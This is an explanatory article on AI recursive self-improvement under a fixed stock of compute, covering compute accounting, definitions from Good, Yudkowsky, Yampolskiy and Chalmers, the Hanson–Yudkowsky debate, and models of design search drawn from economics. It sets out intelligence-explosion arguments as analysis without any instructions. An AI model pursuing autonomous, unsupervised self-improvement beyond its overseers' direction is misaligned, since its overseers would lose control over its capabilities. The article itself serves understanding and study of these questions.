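# Self-improvement of AI systems at constant compute, and its limits

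## What it means for an AI to improve itself without more compute

An AI system improves itself at constant compute when it designs a better-performing version of itself while its computing resources stay fixed. This is a narrow form of recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system carries out the next round of improvement. Researchers treat it separately because chip factories take years to build, whereas new software can be running across an existing data centre within hours. Self-improvement that needs no new hardware could therefore, in principle, proceed much faster than self-improvement that does.

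Suppose a laboratory owns 10,000 chips and cannot get any more. Its best AI system already writes most of its code, and the staff tell it to build a better version of itself using only these chips. The system may rewrite programs, run experiments and train new networks, but while a chip is running an experiment, it can't serve customers or do the system's other work. Six months later the laboratory has a new system with higher test scores. Whether that is self-improvement at constant compute depends on what changed and which resources the laboratory counts as used.

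### The parts of an AI system and how to count compute

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns an input such as a text into an output such as the next word. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them. Its architecture is the arrangement of its parts, including the number of layers, their width, and the connections between them. The designer chooses the architecture first. Training then sets the weights by running the network over huge amounts of text, measuring how far its output was from the right one, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference means using the trained network to produce answers, normally without changing its weights.

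On its own, a network only maps inputs to outputs. To make it perform tasks, engineers surround it with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a working procedure. A network that acts in a loop through such a program is an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls the scaffold a "harness". It notes that an agent can inspect and edit its own harness, which makes rewriting the harness the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself.

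Compute means either the arithmetic operations a computer performs or the stock of chips that performs them. A common rule of thumb puts inference at about two operations per weight for each token (a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word), and training at about six. So for a network with 100 billion weights:

- an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations;
- training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴.

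If each of the laboratory's chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, all the chips together can complete that training run in about 17 days and perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year.

### Three readings of "constant compute"

In one interpretation, constant compute means that the number of operations per answer stays the same. If the old system used 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token reply, the new one may use the same number, and the compute used to train it doesn't count.

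Another reading fixes the number of operations used to train the successor, here 6 × 10²⁴. This reading underlies the usual measure of software progress, algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. Its simplest example is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so a design that is twice as efficient gets 1.2 × 10²⁵ effective operations from the same run.

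In the strictest sense, "constant compute" means that the total stock of chips is fixed. The same chips are used to answer users, train models, and search for improvements, including experiments that fail. Below, "constant compute" has this meaning unless qualified.

In practice, the search for improvements accounts for most of the spending on compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but its total development compute was probably higher, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is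 therefore little evidence of what a laboratory with a fixed stock of compute could have achieved, even though it looks like a better model for less compute when only the final run is counted.

A fixed stock of chips keeps performing operations for as long as it runs, so a laboratory can do more total computation just by waiting. The useful comparison is therefore between what the old and new designs achieve on the same chips over the same period.

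### What does not count, and what makes a gain recursive

Thinking longer about a question does not count as self-improvement. A system that drafts an answer, criticises it and tries again will often do better, and Chen and colleagues cite work in which extra computation at the time of answering helped more than using it for a larger model. But the weights stay frozen, and the gain does not carry over to the next question. If engineers, or the system itself, build this procedure permanently into the scaffold, the design has changed, and the extra tokens count towards the compute it uses.

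Learning facts is harder to separate from self-improvement. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. He argued that human culture grew exponentially because each piece of knowledge made the next easier to acquire, while the brains acquiring it stayed essentially the same. He called such a process weakly self-improving, and called a process strongly self-improving if its gains also increase the improver's intelligence. An AI system that adds this week's news to its memory is only weakly self-improving. The distinction is somewhat less clear for neural networks, because training puts facts and skills into the same weights. A workable test is to pose problems for which the old system already had every fact, and see whether the new one does better. Training text that helps a network learn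 more per example would let it pass this test, so such data counts as software, along with architecture, training method and scaffold.

Buying chips does not count as self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, noted that more memory or a faster processor improves almost any program without making it better at improving itself. He would have counted a system that engineered a faster kind of memory as self-improving, but constant compute excludes that too, since the new memory is new hardware.

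A change can pass all these tests and still be a one-off. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Applied to its own code, it might speed itself up by 20%, then by 3%, and after a few more rounds not at all. The faster compiler has the same set of optimisations as the slow one and soon runs out of places to apply them. Yudkowsky used the same example when he denied that a compiler's gains are self-improvements at all. A gain is recursive only if the new version finds improvements that the old one would have missed, or finds them sooner or with fewer resources.

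Yampolskiy set a very high standard, that improvements must grow larger over time, and in 2015 he knew of no working software that met it. Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, 2026) report systems that do improve how they produce later updates, in limited settings, but insist that repeated optimisation alone does not show recursion. Recursion also does not guarantee acceleration. If successive systems find gains of 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving each time, the loop is fully recursive, but performance never reaches 1.5 times its starting level.

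### Five test cases

The laboratory's new system could have come about in several ways, and the three readings sort them differently.

| Change | Same operations per answer | Same operations to train | Same stock of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster low-level routine | No difference | No difference | Counts |
| Scaffold rewrite, three times the tokens | Fails | Passes, since nothing is retrained | Counts if it beats the old scaffold with equal tokens |
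| Smaller network, equal scores | Counts as a saving | Depends on the training run | Counts once the savings cover any extra training |
| New architecture, trained from scratch | Counts if answers cost no more | Counts if the run costs no more | Counts after the search has paid for itself |
| Efficiency gain spent on more copies | Same answers, more cheaply | No difference | Counts for the group of copies |

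The low-level routine, called a kernel, is a short program that carries out one step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a chip. A faster kernel lets the same chips do more work in a day without changing the network or its answers. These gains run out early. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a kernel already at 50% of the possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports much larger gains on a standing test in which staff give each new Claude model the same code for training a small network and ask for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times the original speed in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code wastes nearly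 all of the chips' time or does needless arithmetic, so it would not carry over to code that engineers have already tuned.

The rewritten scaffold uses three times as much compute per answer, so the laboratory can serve only a third as many answers of the same kind. Higher scores alone are weak evidence of improvement, because the old scaffold might have matched them with three attempts at each problem. A fair comparison gives the old scaffold as much compute per problem as the new one.

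The smaller network may need more compute to train. Suppose the laboratory halves the network to 50 billion weights and keeps the scores level by training on 40 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. Training now takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as before, while each 1,000-token answer takes 10¹⁴ fewer. The savings offset the extra training after 60 billion answers, so the change may be worthwhile for a service with a very large public but not for a research prototype.

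Most people picture self-improvement as an AI finding a new architecture, which is the kind with the worst initial return on compute. Suppose the search uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40% of the year's supply, and finds a design that needs half the training compute for the same capability. A standard run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations on the new design then matches a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ on the old one. If the laboratory had added the search compute to the standard run instead, it could have trained the old design with 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The search is worthwhile only because every later run can reuse the discovery. Each standard run needs 3 × 10²⁴ fewer operations to reach the same capability, so the savings match the compute used in the search after about 17 runs.

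*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reprints a 2025 passage by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett in which AI researchers "on a fixed stock of compute" improve their own algorithms, the better algorithms allow more virtual researchers to run, and these make further progress. Running more copies doesn't make any single copy more capable, but it counts as self-improvement if the system being improved is the whole group. Twice as many researchers may not find twice as much, particularly when their experiments need the same chips.

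### From Good's machine to seed AI

Self-improvement was already on the list of topics for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name (Hall, 2007, *Self-improving AI*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". In the abstract, Good guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use. He put no condition on hardware, so a better machine could simply have been a bigger one.

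Yudkowsky shifted the focus to software. In a paper written in 2002 and published in a book in 2007, he gave the name "seed AI" to a system built from the outset to understand and rewrite its own workings, using each gain to make the next. He listed the ability to absorb new hardware and the ability to improve oneself as separate advantages of artificial minds. He expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages. His 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* made the bolder claim that a capable improving process turned on itself should either stall or run away, with human-scale progress in between very unlikely.

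### Whose self, and how much recursion

A successor trained from scratch shares no weights with the system that designed it, and may share little code. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" means in that case. His concern is practical because improvement depends on a signal of what is better, and something has to produce and revise that signal. Whether that something counts as part of the system depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. Yampolskiy had encountered the same puzzle when considering code, and half-seriously proposed that RSI should stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement".

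The usual solution is to treat the AI that improves itself as a lineage of systems. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic on a future in which each new Claude "could be built by the version before it". This is enough for questions about compute, because the successor takes over its predecessor's chips and its job of designing the next system. Whether any weights survive doesn't affect the compute accounting.

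Salvaggio's question matters more where people remain involved. If the laboratory's staff choose the problems and write the tests, then the laboratory is improving itself, and the AI is one part of it. Yampolskiy called such mixtures indirect recursive improvement, and would not call them self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves were not enhanced. Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as a matter of degree, because the AI is part of the cause of any component it improves, and its share can grow. His view fits the situation in 2026 better. Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, while people still chose most of the goals.

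People disagree at least as widely about the word "recursive". Two researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that all uses of the term have only one thing in common, feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people apply the term to any such feedback. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) defines it almost as broadly, as the use of AI to accelerate AI research. Others require growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark require a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and Chen and colleagues reserve the open-ended form for systems that also change their criteria for judging improvements. Anthropic in mid-2026 was therefore already an example of recursive self-improvement by Whitfill and Wu's definition, although the company described itself as "not there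 yet".

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their models for this reason and instead study self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. The definition of recursive self-improvement given at the start requires neither such acceleration nor full autonomy. The laboratory with 10,000 chips meets that definition once the successor finds the next improvement, with or without human help.

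## The argument that better designs exist and can be found

A system can improve itself at constant compute only if a better design for the same chips exists and the system, with or without human help, can find it. The usual case for believing both has five premises. Yudkowsky, the philosopher David Chalmers and others have defended parts of it, though rarely all in one place:

1. The number of designs that fit on given hardware is vast.
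2. The present design came from a short and narrow search.
3. So better designs very probably exist.
4. An agent as able as the present design's creators can find some of them.
5. A better design is also a better searcher.

If all five hold, the laboratory with 10,000 chips can expect a series of better systems and not just one.

### How many designs there are

In a 2008 post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky considered every mind that can be described in a trillion bits. There are about two to the power of a trillion of them, and all of humanity is a tiny dot on his map of the space. He concluded that a claim about all minds has a huge number of chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has some property has just as many chances to be true. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equated minds with software and argued that there are infinitely many. A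 fixed stock of chips has finite memory, so only a finite number of designs fit on it, but that number is still very large. The number of possible settings for a network with 100 billion 16-bit weights is about 480 billion digits long.

Many of these settings give networks with identical outputs. In a layer of 10,000 units, swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs, and the units have about 10³⁵⁶⁵⁹ possible orders. But dividing the number of settings by that figure for each of 100 layers removes fewer than 4 million of its 480 billion digits. Most of the remaining networks produce gibberish, and many others differ too little to matter. Nobody knows how many meaningfully different designs that leaves. If only one bit in a thousand made a real difference, there would still be two to the power of 1.6 billion designs.

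### Bits of optimization

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure what a search through such a space achieves. His method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-two logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. If a laboratory picks the fourth best of 1,024 candidate designs, four of the 1,024 are at least as good, or one in 256, so the search exerted 8 bits of optimization. Picking the best would have taken 10 bits. A later post, *How to measure optimisation power*, gives a figure of 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million solution.

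Blind search gains about one bit each time the number of tries doubles. The laboratory's chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If training and testing one small candidate network takes 10¹⁸ operations, the chips can try 130 million candidates a year, which gains about 27 bits. Even at one operation per candidate, a year's search would gain only about 87 bits. A training program of just 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits to write out, so nobody will find a good one by drawing characters at random. Successful designers must be using regularities in the space of possible designs to skip nearly all of it.

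The measure depends on what counts as a possible outcome, so adding a thousand broken programs for every working one raises each working design's score by about 10 bits without improving the design. It also ranks designs without showing how far apart they are, so a 20-bit design might be ten times better than a typical one or 1% better. A commenter under the post objected that the formula omits the number of trials. Yudkowsky treated effort separately, by defining intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains. With a fixed stock of chips, whether a search is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes.

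### How narrow the search has been

Researchers have examined only a tiny share of the possible designs, but this does little to show that better ones exist, because it would also be true if they had already found the best one. Supporting the premise requires evidence that they stopped at current designs for some reason other than having run out of improvements.

One such reason is that a full training run takes 17 days, so the laboratory could test only about 21 designs a year at full scale, even if its chips did nothing else. Researchers therefore screen ideas on small networks and test only a few of them on large ones. A design whose advantage appears only in large networks may never get a large trial.

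Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe that designs for images, speech and language, once very different, have been converging on the transformer, a 2017 architecture in which each part of the input can draw directly on every other part. This may be because few other designs are as good, or because the field settled on the transformer early and then spent years tuning chips and programs to suit it, which puts rivals at a disadvantage. The best reason to think better designs remain to be found is that researchers keep finding them. The 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to match GPT-2 would be hard to explain if the designs of 2019 had been close to the best.

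### Whether the rest of the space holds anything better

A large space of designs can still contain nothing better than the current one. There is also a vast number of possible programs for playing noughts and crosses, yet none can do better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Whether a better design exists depends on how quality is distributed among the designs, which can't be inferred from their number.

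The "no free lunch" theorems seem to make matters worse. Suppose a program has studied some labelled photographs and must now label three new ones as cat or dog. There are eight possible sets of right answers, and averaged over all eight, any program gets 1.5 of the three right. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learning method scores 50% on examples it has not seen. He and William Macready extended the theorems to search in 1997. If every way of assigning quality to designs were equally likely, the results of testing a thousand designs would be no guide to the next, and no search method would beat picking at random. On this view, one design can be better than another only for a specified set of problems.

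Goldblum and colleagues answer that almost all the datasets in that average are noise. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ strings of a given length can be shortened by 100 bits or more, so a dataset drawn at random from all possible datasets almost certainly contains no pattern to learn. Real datasets, however, compress well. The team trained networks on tables and images, then used them to compress the correct labels, and succeeded for most of the tables and both image collections. They also rearranged tables, including one on airline delays, as images and fed them to networks built for photographs. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, although the tables have no spatial structure. Real problems apparently share enough structure for one design to be better than another on nearly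 all those people care about.

This answers the theorems as an objection to better learners, but it gives less support to the idea that a search can find better designs. Search depends on a different kind of structure, in which similar designs perform similarly, so that testing one is informative about its neighbours. The main evidence for this structure is that step-by-step improvement has worked for both engineers and evolution. However, if a single general architecture already fits the structure that most problems share, some of the biggest improvements may already have been made.

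In chess, at least, a far better design that needed less hardware was possible in 1997, as a later program showed. That year, IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov with a rating of around 2,700, running at 11.8 billion operations a second. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares it with Deep Rybka 3, which later reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor at 2.4 billion. Under the usual rating formula, a gap of 500 points means that the stronger player takes about 95% of the points. Deep Blue played too few games for its rating to be firm, but the operation count leaves out its hundreds of special chess chips, so the comparison probably understates how much the software improved.

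### The brain as an existence proof

People usually cite the human brain as evidence that the same holds for intelligence in general. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single data-centre chip draws several hundred. It also learns from far fewer words than a language model does. Someone who heard and read 100,000 words every day for 20 years would take in about 730 million, whereas the laboratory's training run used 10 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as much.

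The brain is unlikely to be the best possible design either. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, yet people usually cannot multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Kasparov could compete with Deep Blue while considering only a couple of moves a second, so his brain must have been doing a great deal of computation. Yet a modest desktop processor with the right program plays chess better than he did.

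Comparing brains with chips is harder than these examples suggest. Yudkowsky found sources that put the average synapse at 0.003 to 10 activations a second, and a cruder count in the same paper uses 100. If each activation counts as one operation, the brain performs between 3 × 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, or between 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ over the first 30 years of life. The laboratory's training run used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 20,000 times the low figure but less than the high one. If one activation is equivalent to many arithmetic operations, as some neuroscientists believe, the brain may use at least as much compute as the training run.

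The brain is an efficient design for nerve cells, which store and process information in the same place. Chips spend much of their time and energy moving numbers between memory and processor, so a faithful copy of the brain might run very badly on them. A child also starts with wiring that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to select, so counting only the child's own experience leaves out most of the search. The size of the human genome partly answers this second objection. The genome holds about 6 billion bits, far too few to specify 10¹⁴ connections one by one, so the child must inherit mostly a compact set of rules for growing and learning. A designer of AI would like to find just such a set of learning rules. The brain is therefore strong evidence that methods exist which need far less data, and weaker evidence that they would also need less compute on the laboratory's chips.

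### Whether a capable agent can find one

Chalmers based his case for finding better designs on "extendible methods", his term for methods of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of the same person is no more intelligent. He thought machine learning was extendible, because people who use it to build a human-level system can soon build a more intelligent one by improving the learning algorithm and extending the training. Extending the training usually takes more compute, so at constant compute only improving the algorithm remains. Chalmers's main support for the claim that the algorithm can be improved was that almost every program written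 so far could be.

An agent as capable as its designers can, by assumption, find the design they found, but the next one may be harder. Yampolskiy distinguished two ways to search for a better design. The first is to go through every possible program up to some length until one provably does better, which is certain to succeed if such a program exists but would take far too long. The second is to engineer and test a replacement, as scientists do. In 2015 he wrote that the field's fundamental open problem is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

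The search might also get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist further away. Chalmers thought this unlikely because a design can change in so many directions, and it is stuck only if all of them make it worse. He added that a designer can see a promising region some distance away and go straight to it. Both replies are reasonable, but he did not discuss the fact that more directions may also mean more changes to try. If one change in a million is an improvement, the design is not at a local maximum, but a designer who picks changes at random will need about a million tests to find an improvement.

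Some critics expect each gain to require many times the testing effort of the last, until progress slows to a halt. Yudkowsky replied by citing the fossil record. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times harder than the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Brains also grew as they evolved, although the human brain uses a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, better wiring would have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy.

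Human evolution is weaker evidence about constant compute than it seems, because human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', so evolution was adding hardware as well as improving the design. Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference is in the algorithms, since size alone can change quickly, but fossils mainly record size. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, which would hide any increase in the difficulty of finding improvements. Finally, only intelligent species can study their own evolution, so we would see a history of success even if evolution got stuck on most planets.

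### Architecture or accumulated knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the gains come from better designs. He debated Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, and their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought that a mind's ability comes mostly from the many useful things it knows, and only a little from a few deep principles of architecture. He sided with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from his learning program Eurisko that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and who then started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. If Hanson is right, an agent with a cleverer architecture gains little until it has also accumulated the knowledge of a whole civilisation. "As able as its designers" would then mean as able as a worldwide research community, with its libraries and decades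 of failed attempts.

The dispute depends partly on why people went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not. People have larger and better-organised brains, but there are also far more of them, and they can pass on what they learn through language and writing. Yudkowsky concedes that the more of the difference shared knowledge explains, the less individual brains explain, and that learning to accumulate knowledge may be a gain that a species can make only once. But he doubts that chimpanzees who could copy skills into one another's brains would understand linear algebra even after a million years. Human brains barely changed while culture grew, so history shows how far knowledge can go with a fixed architecture, but not what would happen if the architecture improved too.

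AI systems since then have supported each man on a different point. Language models acquired their knowledge by training a fairly simple, general architecture, not by having people enter it by hand, which counts against Lenat's programme and in favour of general learning methods. But these models become useful only after training on trillions of words that people wrote, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. His view would change the form of self-improvement more than it would rule it out. Training data counts as software here, so the laboratory's AI could work on producing better data, and each successor could inherit everything its predecessor had collected. However, some knowledge comes only from trying things in the world, no matter how well an AI learns from text.

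### Whether a better design is a better searcher

Self-improvement can repeat only if each new system is better at designing systems than the one before. Improvement at another task doesn't guarantee this. Rybka plays better chess than Deep Blue, but it can't write a better chess program. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regarded it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

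Chalmers also showed that the argument does not depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some capacity, such as programming, that each system can increase in the successor it builds, and it needs other abilities to rise along with that one. The second requirement would fail if programming ability rose sharply while scientific or social judgment stayed the same. To support proportionality, he gave the example of Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person was modest on a scale that runs from mice to humans, but was enough for him to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. One famous case is weak evidence for a general law, and Turing built on other people's mathematics. Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

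Nick Bostrom put the same issue as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to being improved. (Optimization power here means effort applied over time, and not Yudkowsky's bits.) As the system gets better it can contribute more of the effort itself. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what follows from different assumptions about recalcitrance. If I is the system's intelligence, and effort rises in step with it while recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then

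dI/dt = (αI + β) / k,

where α is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. This gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel and growth becomes a straight line. Suppose a system without outside help starts by improving at 10% a year. With constant recalcitrance it doubles about every seven years. With rising recalcitrance it adds the same amount each year, so the first doubling takes ten years, the second 20 and the third 40.

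The equation does not determine which assumption is right. Recalcitrance might even fall for a while. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an archived blog post, cites the experience curve, the tendency of an industry's costs to fall as its cumulative output grows. But it notes that in many industries output doubles in less time than costs take to halve, so steady progress depends on ever-growing effort.

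Benthall then argued that recalcitrance must be high, at least for prediction, which he considered part of what it means to be intelligent in any domain. He modelled a predictor that starts with prior probabilities for various hypotheses and updates them on data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Such a predictor can improve in four ways:

| What improves | What limits it, according to Benthall |
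|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It cannot be better than perfect |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| Prior probabilities | The system has no intelligent way to change them without data |
| Data | No fixed limit, but the system has to get it from the world |

He concluded that a system can improve only a limited amount by rewriting its own algorithm, and that to predict better it would most need faster hardware and better data.

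Benthall's limit constrains only systems that are near it, and he does not estimate how near current systems are. Exact Bayesian updating over a rich set of hypotheses takes far more computation than any data centre can supply, so every real system approximates it, and one approximation can be vastly better than another on the same chips. His point about priors is also less damaging than it seems. A network's architecture acts as a kind of prior, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and engineers choose architectures based on what worked on earlier problems. Benthall could call this learning from data, but the laboratory already has that data. Finally, many problems require no new observations. A chess position or a mathematical conjecture contains all the information needed to solve it, and the solver lacks only a good enough method or enough time.

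Benthall's argument is strongest when applied to the search for better designs. To predict which of two architectures will do better, a system needs data about architectures, and the main way to get that data is to train networks and test them. A better searcher will waste less compute on these experiments, but it will probably still need them.

The case for self-improvement at constant compute therefore depends mostly on the fourth and fifth premises. It is easy to defend the claim that better designs exist, and chess, the brain and continuing progress support it far more than the size of the design space does. It is much harder to show that an AI can find them with a reasonable amount of compute, because even a search that is certain to succeed may not be worth running. The architecture search described earlier took 17 runs to recover the compute it used. If the same discovery had needed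 ten times as many experiments, the search would have occupied every chip for almost four years and taken 167 runs to recover its compute.

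## How much better a design a longer search finds

Whether a longer search is worth its compute depends on how quickly the best design found so far improves as more designs are tested. In the simplest model, each tested design is an independent random draw from a distribution of quality, and the laboratory keeps only the best. Quality can be any score, such as accuracy or compute saved. The model also assumes that each test is exact, although in practice noise can make a mediocre design look like the best one.

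### The best of N draws

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. According to Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the best of N draws then lies on average about

(0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. This comes to 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. The first hundredfold increase in testing adds about 1.4 standard deviations, and the next adds only 1.0.

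If the laboratory with 10,000 chips spends a year on 1,000 trials, each trial can use 1.3 × 10²³ operations. If it then finds a design that halves the operations a trial needs, an equally long search can cover 2,000 designs. This raises the expected best design from 3.24 to 3.44 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 0.2. The resulting gain in efficiency depends on how widely designs differ. If one standard deviation doubles a design's efficiency, the extra trials improve efficiency by about 14%. For them to halve the operations needed again, one standard deviation would have to multiply efficiency by about 35.

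Other distributions give very different answers, because the answer depends on the upper tail, the rare designs far better than the rest. With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding a given quality falls by the same factor for each extra unit of quality. With a power-law (Pareto) tail, it falls by a factor of 2^α each time the quality doubles, so exceptional designs are more common when α is smaller.

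| Distribution of quality | How the best of N grows | Effect of 2,000 trials instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a hard ceiling | Towards the ceiling | Halves the remaining gap |
| Normal | Roughly as the square root of ln N | Adds 0.2 standard deviations |
| Exponential | As ln N | Adds 0.7 standard deviations |
| Power law, α = 5 | As N^(1/5) | 15% better |
| Power law, α = 2 | As N^(1/2) | 41% better |
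| Power law, α = 1 | As N | Twice as good |

The expected number of improvements is the same in every row. Kortum (1994) pointed out in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* that each of N independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the latest has a 1/N chance of setting a record. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, or about 7.5 in 1,000 trials and 14.4 in a million. The distribution affects only how much each record improves on the previous one. With a ceiling, the improvements shrink towards zero. On average, they stay the same size with an exponential tail and the same percentage with a power law.

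With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory can speed up its search only by reducing the compute each trial uses. Suppose that doubling a design's efficiency halves the compute per trial, so the laboratory can run twice as many. Progress then keeps its pace only if the chance that a trial brings a further gain of, say, 2% falls by no more than half. If the distribution of designs has a power-law tail with exponent α, that chance falls by a factor of 2^α. Gains fade if α is above 1, continue at a steady percentage rate if it equals 1, and accelerate if it is below 1. With a normal or exponential tail, they eventually fade. An α of 1 or less is an extreme assumption, because the distribution then has an infinite mean.

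### Economic theories of search

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this model to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers draw production techniques at random and patent any that beats the best so far. If the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, the stock of past draws eventually grows at that rate too, and the chance that a new draw sets a record falls just as fast. The number of patents per year therefore stays the same. For productivity to grow steadily as well, the average patent must always bring the same percentage improvement, and Kortum proved that this happens only if techniques are drawn from a power law.

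Steady growth in this theory requires a growing research effort. If the laboratory runs the same number of trials every year, its stock of trials doubles in the second year but grows by only 10% in the eleventh. With an α of 5, the expected gain falls from 15% to 2%. Kortum reported that most estimates for industry implied an α above 10, in which case doubling all past research would raise productivity by less than 7%. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that such estimates can be highly uncertain.

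Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on theories of innovation, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas include 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more ideas. A few rounds later there are 1.6 million pairs to test, and the next round has 153 million.

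Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to process ideas, not the supply of them. The laboratory would reach that limit immediately. At 1,000 trials a year, it would need almost five years to test the first 4,950 pairs, and it would find about ten useful ideas a year however many pairs remained untested. In Weitzman's theory, an economy can raise this limit by reinvesting its income in more research. A laboratory that can't buy chips can raise it only if its discoveries reduce the compute each trial needs.

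*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) combines the two theories. Each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or not, which gives 2ᴺ recipes, and the quality of each recipe is an independent draw. If the distribution of quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to N. So if researchers add ingredients at a constant percentage rate and evaluate every resulting recipe, the best quality grows at the same rate, and no power law is necessary. With a normal distribution it grows half as fast, and with a power law its growth rate keeps rising.

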